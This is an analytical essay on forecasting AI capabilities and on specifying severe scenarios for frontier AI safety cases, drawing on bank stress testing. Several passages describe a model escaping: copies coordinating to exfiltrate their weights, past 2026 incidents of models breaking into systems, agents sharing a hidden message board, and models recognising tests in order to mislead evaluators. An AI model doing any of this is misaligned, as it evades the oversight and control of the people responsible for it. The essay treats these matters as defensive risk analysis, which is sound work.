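The threshold's second condition is harder to check. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation, but that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would make the pace about 1.7 times the old one. Whether that counts toward Anthropic's threshold depends on how strictly "plausibly due to AI" is read. It also depends on the baseline, because Anthropic's threshold starts from the fastest pace before AI contributed much, while METR's comparison period runs to October 2025. If AI was already helping by then, METR's baseline is too fast and its ratio too low.

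Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She also works out what it implies about the staff. A model improves through more computing power and through better methods, and AI researchers mainly speed up the second. To double the overall pace, she estimates, methods must improve 2 to 3 times as fast. But researchers need computing power for experiments as well as labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the computing power stays the same,

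speed of finding better methods = √(speed of labour)

so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which leads her to a rough figure of 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

The two figures agree well, but METR's earlier research found that people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar conversion, in which a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress 1.75 times as fast. The post described a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely at the time.

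The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling could be the same effect arriving later.

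If that is right, Anthropic's pace did double, but the second condition isn't met, and the speed-up need not cause further speed-ups. The public scores fit this account about as well as they fit METR's. METR may have good reasons for its 80%, but Cotra notes that they were redacted. The company's statement of 10 November rests on expected progress, so it doesn't settle the question.

### A year without a catastrophe

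The developers can fairly say that the harm ceilings held. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, even if they had crossed the early-warning threshold. A model can cross that threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger is high.

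A year without a catastrophe is, on its own, weak evidence that the risk was low. Such a year had a 99.9% chance of happening if the true risk was 0.1%, and a 95% chance if it was 5%. Someone who started out undecided between those two figures should lean only very slightly towards the lower one.

The broken premises are more informative. They suggest that the chance of a flaw in the argument, which Ord and colleagues write as P(not A), is larger than a confident report implies. It is hard to say how much larger, because nobody has counted the premises that held. The broken premises also suggest that the harm given a flaw was limited for the models of mid-2026. Isolation failed, filters were off and staff overlooked alerts, and the outcome was a handful of break-ins. Later models could do more damage given the same flaw.

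Most of the corrections were for the worse: there were more intrusions than first reported, the model's behaviour was among the causes, or a safeguard was weaker than assumed. If a developer's first statements were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, some corrections should have been reassuring. Selection may explain part of this pattern, because companies rarely investigate a test they think went well, and a company that finds it was too cautious has little reason to announce it.

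But a working process should publish corrections, and a developer that never revised a rating would deserve less trust. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing mistakes and says he would have expected some at least as bad. OpenAI's disclosure of an intrusion also led Anthropic to look for intrusions, and Anthropic found the fourth because METR was going to examine the records.

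## How often AI forecasts have contained the outcome

When Anthropic said in November that it had met its early-warning threshold, it was relying on a forecast of its own progress. Most risk assessments depend on a forecast of some kind, if only the assumption that models won't gain a dangerous ability before the next report. Outside forecasters have made enough predictions about AI to show how accurate such forecasts are. But most gave a median or a single probability, and only a range can be scored for coverage. A good median should be too low about half the time, and events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, so it takes many questions to tell whether a forecaster is bad or just unlucky.

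### Maths scores and the Olympiad

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
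|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The MATH and MMLU results were both in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. If four 90% intervals are well calibrated and the outcomes are independent, two or more outcomes will fall outside their intervals only about 5% of the time. These outcomes weren't independent, since better language models raised both scores. But the following year MMLU was again far outside the predicted range, while MATH was inside it, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. Over the two years, three of the four results on the two language benchmarks fell outside the forecast ranges.

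The forecasters had some excuses. Hypermind limited how wide a range they could enter, and one of them, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit was why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval. He didn't think it explained his MATH miss. The 50.3% MATH score also came out on the day the question closed. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the range. Its forecasters gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50.3% by then, and models reached that level four years early.

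Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. When the institute checked the forecasts' accuracy in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened.

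| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The real chance was much higher, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would get all four wrong, just as one burst of inflation threw off several of the Bank of England's forecasts.

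The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes no change or one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving variables, for which assuming little change works well.

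The institute found no consistent link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a good forecasting record on benchmarks doesn't show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

### A virology test passed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked for forecasts closer to those a developer's risk report has to make. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without assumptions about AI and then under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do. The study gives the median expert's answers.

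| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI and screening of genetic orders | 0.4% |

The troubleshooting test, called the Virology Capabilities Test, has questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. Because the experts' risk estimates depended so much on this test, the researchers then compared AI with human teams on it. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years earlier than the median respondent expected.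 Models had probably also reached a second ability from the survey, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

This is one clear miss by a median, so it gives no coverage figure. It does undermine the 0.3% baseline. Suppose a forecaster gave a probability q to AI passing the test by early 2026, the date the survey specified, and thought the risk would be r if it didn't. To be consistent, the forecaster needs

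0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 20%. If q was 5%, r was about 0.24%. Once AI has passed the test, q is 1 and the same forecaster's estimate becomes 1.5%, five times the baseline of 0.3%. Medians taken across different people need not fit this equation exactly. A risk report that quoted the 0.3% would have understated the risk by the experts' own estimates, unless they had also misjudged how passing the test would affect the risk.

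The experts' 0.4% figure assumes that hypothetical safeguards are in force: a requirement to keep frontier models proprietary, protections against users who try to trick the models, and a law that makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and the customers who place them. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in filtering contractors' chats shows that a safeguard can exist without covering everyone.

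### What the same models did for novices in a laboratory

Forecasters made the opposite mistake about practical help. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial in which 153 novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus, skills needed to reconstruct a dangerous one. All of them had internet access, and half could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with predictions from 77 forecasters.

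| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the trial could not detect a small effect. If the true success rate with AI were 10%, four or fewer people would succeed in about one trial in ten. If it were 27%, that would happen in only about one trial in a million, so the median forecast was clearly too high.

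The models in the trial came from roughly the same period as o3. Experts had expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a test, while forecasters overestimated how much similar models would help a beginner in the lab. The second error was a consequence-model error, like those in the bank stress tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the related point that biological benchmarks often leave out the complexities of real work, so a near-perfect score is hard to interpret.

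The trial is some reassurance about AI in 2025, but less about the stronger models that came later or about trained biologists, who might benefit more than novices. When the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

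They also predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. Half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. That range shows how closely the forecasters agreed after seeing the first result, and is not a prediction interval. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes would fall inside it.

### The best coverage data

In an AI Digest survey run at the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress through 2025. Some gave 80% intervals, which makes the survey the best available record for measuring how often forecast ranges contained the outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

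| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
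| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Together, about 702 of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, or 77%, which is close to the promised 80%. For the five benchmarks the figure is 81%, and for revenue and public concern it is 65%. (The OSWorld figure may be slightly off, because Epoch AI later corrected the final score from 66.3%.)

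The 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, and one surprising outcome can fall outside everyone's intervals at once. Treating the seven questions as the sample gives average coverage of 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 87%, so the forecasters may have been perfectly calibrated or somewhat overconfident. Only about a third of those who answered each question gave a usable interval, and most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their good record on benchmarks may not extend to people who expect slower progress, although respondents who expected slower progress scored about as well as the others in the survey.

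The largest misses were on the questions that matter most for risk. Forecasters underestimated the hacking score by 20 percentage points, partly because some thought developers would be reluctant to report a high one. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks forecasters mainly underestimated how much models could help people without specialist training. But OpenAI's rating is a judgement about such help, and Active Site detected none in its trial of that summer's models.

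### Forecasts for 2026

AI has already passed the levels that several forecasts predicted for 2026. Most of these forecasts concern METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that a model completes half the time. In January, Ajeya Cotra published a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon by the end of the year, with a 60% interval from 15 to about 40 hours, on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. The record was then just under five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 would have given slightly less than 20 by the end of the year.

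Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the outcome is already at the top of Cotra's interval and twice what the long-run trend implied. One interval is not enough to judge her calibration. METR's own staff were also surprised. Ten of them had given an average probability of 29% to a time horizon above 32 hours by the end of the year, in an informal poll described on the prediction-market page *Best METR time horizons in 2026*.

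AI nearly reached a larger panel's end-of-2026 forecast before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute used a stricter standard, asking experts and superforecasters for the longest task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from a record of 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would pass both medians about three weeks later.

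In March, Cotra had already called her January forecast too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed the true time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. Judging by the November figures, her revised forecast may turn out too high.

She did better on practical tasks. She had listed five that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. By 13 August, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, completing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had not clearly done any of the harder ones, though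 Cotra thought it had met the maths one in spirit. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

### When the test runs out

METR's task suite became a worse measure as models improved. In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains all of Cotra's 15-to-40-hour range, so even if this had been the year's final result, nobody could have told whether her forecast was right. METR has since added longer tasks, which helps but makes earlier and later scores harder to compare. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' 2026 paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, mentions the measurement problem.

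A nearly saturated benchmark can also make forecasters look good. In Epoch AI's tests, 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified had been solved by at least one model by the end of 2025. A forecast of 88% therefore had little room to be too low, however much models improved at writing software.

Higher benchmark scores don't always mean better performance on work that is harder to grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about when AI will replace researchers.

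### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some well-known forecasts overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that, by the end of 2025, AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. These changes may still come, but a planner who relied on the predicted dates would have prepared too early.

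Steep extrapolations also failed in 2025. The scenario *AI 2027*, published that spring, forecast that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. A commenter under *tdko's Shortform*, by tdo (2025), put the actual score at about 75%, and it was only 80.9% in December. Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve had AI completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025, yet the record was only 1.5 hours in April 2026. Coding progress then sped up, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the scenario's authors moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

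Experts have also given ranges that were wide enough. In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, only one of the 90% intervals that could be checked by 2023 had failed, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. In the one that failed, the researchers were 90% sure that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

### Which forecasts get remembered

Comparing the two failure rates can't show whether AI forecasts are usually too slow or too fast, because striking failures are easy to find in both directions. AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest predictions, and bold claims about AI tend to promise too much too soon. Researchers are more likely to write about a test that AI passed five years early than about one it passed on schedule.

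The 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey are better evidence, because their organisers fixed the questions in advance and reported the results whichever way they went. The choice of questions may still overrepresent rapid gains compared with AI progress as a whole, because forecasters prefer benchmarks on which models are still poor but improving.

Some forecasts also become impossible to check. The median respondent in the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion to "high" in 2025, but OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April.

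## How to specify severe scenarios for AI

Nobody can reliably forecast what AI models will be able to do in a year, so a developer has to choose a severe case to prepare for and describe it precisely enough for outsiders to see what it covers. Even careful developers can fail to do this. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praised its clear structure but found that the company had not defined severe harm. They had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

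The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a small research group or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. If it was only a research exercise, these gaps matter less.

### What a scenario has to contain

A usable scenario should settle seven points, and bank stress tests have already gone wrong on each of them.

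| What to state | The banking failure it answers |
|---|---|
| The model's abilities, including any it may gain while the scenario is in force | OFHEO tested only existing loans, but more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007 |
| What the attacker or the model does | The European tests left out lenders who withdraw their money, which is what happened to Dexia |
| Which safeguards fail and which still work | The 2011 European test relied on a promise that no government would default |
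| How long the trouble lasts | Of the Federal Reserve's three pandemic scenarios, the one with the highest unemployment had the smallest losses, because it was short |
| The harm, counting every kind that matters | Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio left out about $15 billion of losses on bonds |
| The probability, or a statement that none is claimed | Economists called Fannie Mae's risk of insolvency "effectively zero", which was true only if the stress test was severe enough |
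| When the scenario expires | OFHEO was still using a default model in 2008 that it had estimated from loans made before 1998 |

The harm needs its own entry so that reviewers can later tell a consequence-model error from a scenario that was too mild.

Safety-case researchers ask for much of the same information. The UK AI Security Institute ties a safety case to "a particular training or deployment context", so a change of context requires a new argument. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) want developers to specify the system, any time limit, and the changes that would require an update. In their example, a developer leaves a buffer for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

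A scenario should expire when a model passes a stated level of ability, as well as on a set date. AI matched the best team on the virology test more than five years before the median forecaster expected, so a scenario built on that forecast would have stayed in force long after its main assumption had failed.

Most AI scenarios should follow the Fed's in claiming no probability. A developer that does claim one should attach it to a defined harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all with the claim that the probability of harm above a given number of dollars or deaths is at most a given percentage. The second claim is more modest and easier to support.

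### Rewriting a vague worst case

One of the eight pathways in Anthropic's threat model is that a model copies itself out of the company and operates independently. A developer could turn this into a scenario as follows, with numbers invented for the example:

- Abilities: the model can do a week of expert software work unaided and find unknown security flaws. It is as capable as the best model the developer expects to have in six months.
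- Behaviour: 1,000 copies working on internal code coordinate to send the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to rented servers.
- Safeguards: a configuration error leaves the network open to the internet, and staff dismiss the first alert as a false alarm. Cloud companies still shut down servers when the developer asks.
- Duration: the developer discovers the escape after 30 days and needs another 60 to shut down the last copy.
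- Harm: theft and disrupted services cost $5 billion, and hospital outages cause 200 deaths.
- Probability: none claimed.
- Expiry: in six months, or as soon as any of the developer's models exceeds the stated abilities.

Versions of the coordination, the open connection and the mishandled alert all happened in 2026, so this scenario is hard to call far-fetched. Critics can also now argue about particular numbers. For example, 30 days may be too short, since Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems in January. And the developer can plan for specific problems, such as finding 1,000 copies on other companies' servers.

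### Searching for the worst plausible case

A precise scenario can still describe the wrong danger, as the Fed's recession scenario did for Silicon Valley Bank. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) replaces hand-picked scenarios with a computer search. The search finds the scenario that would lose the bank the most money within a set limit on how implausible a scenario may be.

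They measure implausibility by the Mahalanobis distance,

d(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

where r lists the values of the risk factors in a scenario, such as economic output and interest rates, and μ lists their expected values. C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how closely it moves with the others. For a single factor, d is simply the number of standard deviations from the expected value.

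With several factors, the distance also depends on whether they move in their usual way. Suppose that unemployment and the fall in house prices have a correlation of 0.8. A scenario where both are 2 standard deviations worse than expected has a distance of 2.1. If unemployment is 2 standard deviations worse but house prices are 2 standard deviations better, the distance is 6.3, because the two rarely move that way. The search is then

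worst case = the largest loss L(r) among all scenarios with d(r) ≤ k

A higher limit k allows harsher but less plausible scenarios.

Breuer and his co-authors tried this on 100 loans of €10,000 each, made in Swiss francs to borrowers who earn euros. The bank expected a profit of about €16,000, and a 3% fall in output, with a distance of 5.42, lowered that only to €15,950. The search found an equally plausible scenario, driven mainly by the exchange rate, in which the bank lost €98,101. That was more than the €80,000 of capital it had to hold against the loans. The method helps most when the tester has picked the wrong variable, as with output here. The search made much less difference for similar loans in euros, where expected profit was €14,249 after the fall in output and €13,291 in the worst case.

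The danger was real. A euro bought about 1.5 Swiss francs in 2009 and briefly less than 1.10 in August 2011.

The direction of the danger can also change with severity. For Swiss franc loans to safer borrowers, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the bank's income in euros but left a profit of €13,859. Within a distance of 6, it was a much stronger franc, which made the debts too large for many borrowers to repay and led to a loss of €135,203. A bank that tested only up to a distance of 4 would have prepared for the wrong currency movement.

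Breuer and colleagues say their method misses no scenario that is both harmful and plausible, but this holds only within their model. They estimated the covariance matrix by simulating a statistical model of past data, so a calm period in that data can make large moves look too unlikely. On a bell curve, a move of 5.42 standard deviations should almost never happen, yet output in the euro area fell by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper appeared. *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) extended the search from single outcomes to whole probability distributions, but it still measures plausibility by the distance from a starting distribution, which somebody has to choose.

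### What can stand in for the search

AI developers can't run this search because they have no covariance matrix. To estimate one, they would need repeated measurements of the same quantities under reasonably stable conditions. For seven quantities, the matrix has 28 distinct entries, and a sample estimate can't be inverted with fewer than eight observations. Developers have a handful of serious incidents, each involving different models and safeguards. Some important factors, such as a model's goals, have no agreed unit.

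Adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, keeps the search but replaces the limit on plausibility with a budget:

worst case = the most harm among all attacks that cost no more than B

The budget can include money, skill, time and computing power. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes a hypothetical developer that measures how much effort it takes to evade its safeguards, then uses that figure in a model of how much the AI would help someone do harm. This approach works reasonably well for deliberate attacks, but a budget is little help in estimating how likely an accident is.

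Testers also find only the attacks they think of. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety Cases* that testers "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so a developer has to argue that its testers are about as good as real attackers. They also suggest a margin of safety. If a model can't do even a much easier version of a dangerous task, an overlooked trick is less likely to make it dangerous. The Swiss franc example shows the limits of this margin, since stronger models may fail in a different way. For example, a weak model might at worst make careless mistakes, while a stronger one might hide what it is doing.

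A reverse stress test turns the search around by fixing the loss and looking for the most plausible way to reach it:

minimise d(r) among all scenarios with L(r) ≥ the chosen loss

*Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) uses this definition for banks and adds a set of scenarios similar to the most plausible one. AI developers lack a covariance matrix, but they could instead look for the fewest separate failures that would allow a given harm. A catastrophe that needs five unrelated failures is probably less likely than one that needs two. Developers should list several combinations, because preventing one doesn't prevent the others.

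Neither substitute measures plausibility, so the developer still has to choose the limit by judgement. Finance hasn't fully solved this problem either. *Notes on Correlation Stress Tests* (2025) describes the meaning of plausibility as unclear and a universal measure of it as unlikely.

### When safeguards fail together

Counting failures works only if they really are separate. Suppose three safeguards each fail 5% of the time and a catastrophe requires all three to fail. If they fail independently, the chance is

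0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 8,000

Now suppose that 1% of the time a shared cause defeats all three safeguards at once. The chance that all three fail is then about 1%, or about 80 times what it would be if they failed independently. Each safeguard still fails only 5% of the time, so a developer that tests each one separately would see no difference between the two situations.

The developer can halve the risk by halving the probability of the shared cause. Eliminating all the unrelated failures would leave the risk at 1%, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

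Many causes could make several AI safeguards fail at once. A model that recognises tests could mislead both the people measuring its abilities and those checking its behaviour. One configuration error can open a network and disconnect a monitor. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn against treating AI systems like human employees, since AI systems are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. A scenario should therefore name at least one cause that defeats several safeguards together.

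Repeated attempts raise a similar problem. Clymer and colleagues call it naive to treat them as independent, partly because a developer that catches one attempt will try to prevent the next. If it shuts everything down the first time it catches a model, and the attempts are otherwise independent, the chance that one succeeds first is

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

For example, if each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and an 18% chance of being caught, the risk that one eventually succeeds is 10%, however many attempts the models make one after another. If 100 copies try at once, staff have no time to react and the risk is 87%. The 10% also assumes that staff shut everything down when they catch an attempt, which OpenAI's staff did not do when they found the agents' message board. A model may also learn about its safeguards from failed attempts that nobody notices, so Clymer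 and his co-authors suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

### An allowance for what nobody listed

A developer can do all of this and still miss a route to harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% for identifying unknown risks.

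The review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows how an outsider can find a gap. The company had argued that a misaligned model would need great skill at acting secretly to cause severe harm. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024. It crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, without anyone having to hide anything. (Their other example, a trading error at Knight Capital in 2012, cost over $460 million, which is below their own threshold for severe harm.) The update was an accident, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind meant to cover accidents. Still, a model with permission to change important software could do similar damage without much stealth.

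Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft. Writing a risk case gives the experts a reason to look for gaps, but they may still miss some.

Researchers disagree about what to do with remaining doubts. In safety cases, a specific reason why the argument might fail is called a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a worked example with a table of defeaters, some of them unresolved, and cautions that these don't mean the case will fail. Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors take the stricter view that developers should assess the risk from each remaining doubt and explain why that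 risk is acceptable, which Google DeepMind had not done. The stricter rule is better for severe scenarios because a list of doubts without estimates of their importance doesn't help anyone decide how much protection is enough.

A table can't include doubts that nobody has thought of, so the developer should add a written allowance for them to the risk from the listed routes. Anthropic's equation already has a place for this uncovered risk, but in Claim 7 the company treats the list as sufficient. Adding an explicit allowance would mean assuming that the list is incomplete.

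Its size is hard to defend, but there are ways to start. Two teams could list routes to harm without seeing each other's work, as the reviewers recommend for outside reviews. Ecologists use a similar comparison to estimate how many animals they have missed. If one team finds 8 routes, the other finds 10, and 5 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

8 × 10 / 5 = 16

The teams have found 13 different routes, so about 3 are missing. Teams with similar training will find more of the same routes, which makes the list look more complete than it is. If the teams had 7 routes in common, the estimated total would fall to about 11, the number they would already have found. The method also ignores how severe each route is, and a single missing route could be worse than all the others.

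A severe scenario can also start from doubt about the argument that a model is safe. Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, assuming the parts were independent and all had to be true. With 50 parts at the same confidence, overall confidence would fall to 70%. Several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it.

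Their fragment came from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). AISI, whose researchers helped write the template, says a full safety case would also cover matters such as safety culture and staff training. Somebody would have to support those additional claims, and poor handling of alerts was one of the failures in 2026.

Even 5% doubt about a safety argument is large compared with the risk limits researchers discuss. Buhl, Sett and their co-authors give an example limit of 1 in 10 million per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If there is a 5% chance that the safety argument is wrong, the yearly risk when it is wrong must be below 2 in a million to meet the limit. A developer could rarely show that for a very capable model, so the allowance for a wrong argument would often be larger than the risk from the listed routes.

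The allowance should have a minimum that rises with the model's abilities, rather than being set as a percentage of the listed risk. With a percentage, a developer that listed fewer routes would get a smaller allowance, even though a short list should raise more doubt. The minimum would be partly a convention, as is the 2.5% minimum for banks' stress capital buffer.

Unlike a bank's capital, the allowance in a risk report doesn't absorb losses. The developer should therefore have to back it with protections that don't depend on how the harm comes about, such as limits on what models can access, a tested shutdown procedure, and staff with the authority to use it.

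### Four objections

AI has no history of large losses from which to judge severity, but developers can borrow the scale of harm from other events, such as software failures and epidemics. Without that history, nobody can yet say whether one AI scenario is as severe as another unless both use the same measures.

A stronger objection is that attackers adapt. A recession doesn't change because the Fed has published a scenario, but criminals can study a developer's safeguards and look for ways around them. A capable model might do the same. The scenario should therefore assume that the attacker knows how the safeguards work, and testers should repeat the test after each important change. Even then, the result holds only for the stated budget, and attackers' costs may fall quickly as AI improves.

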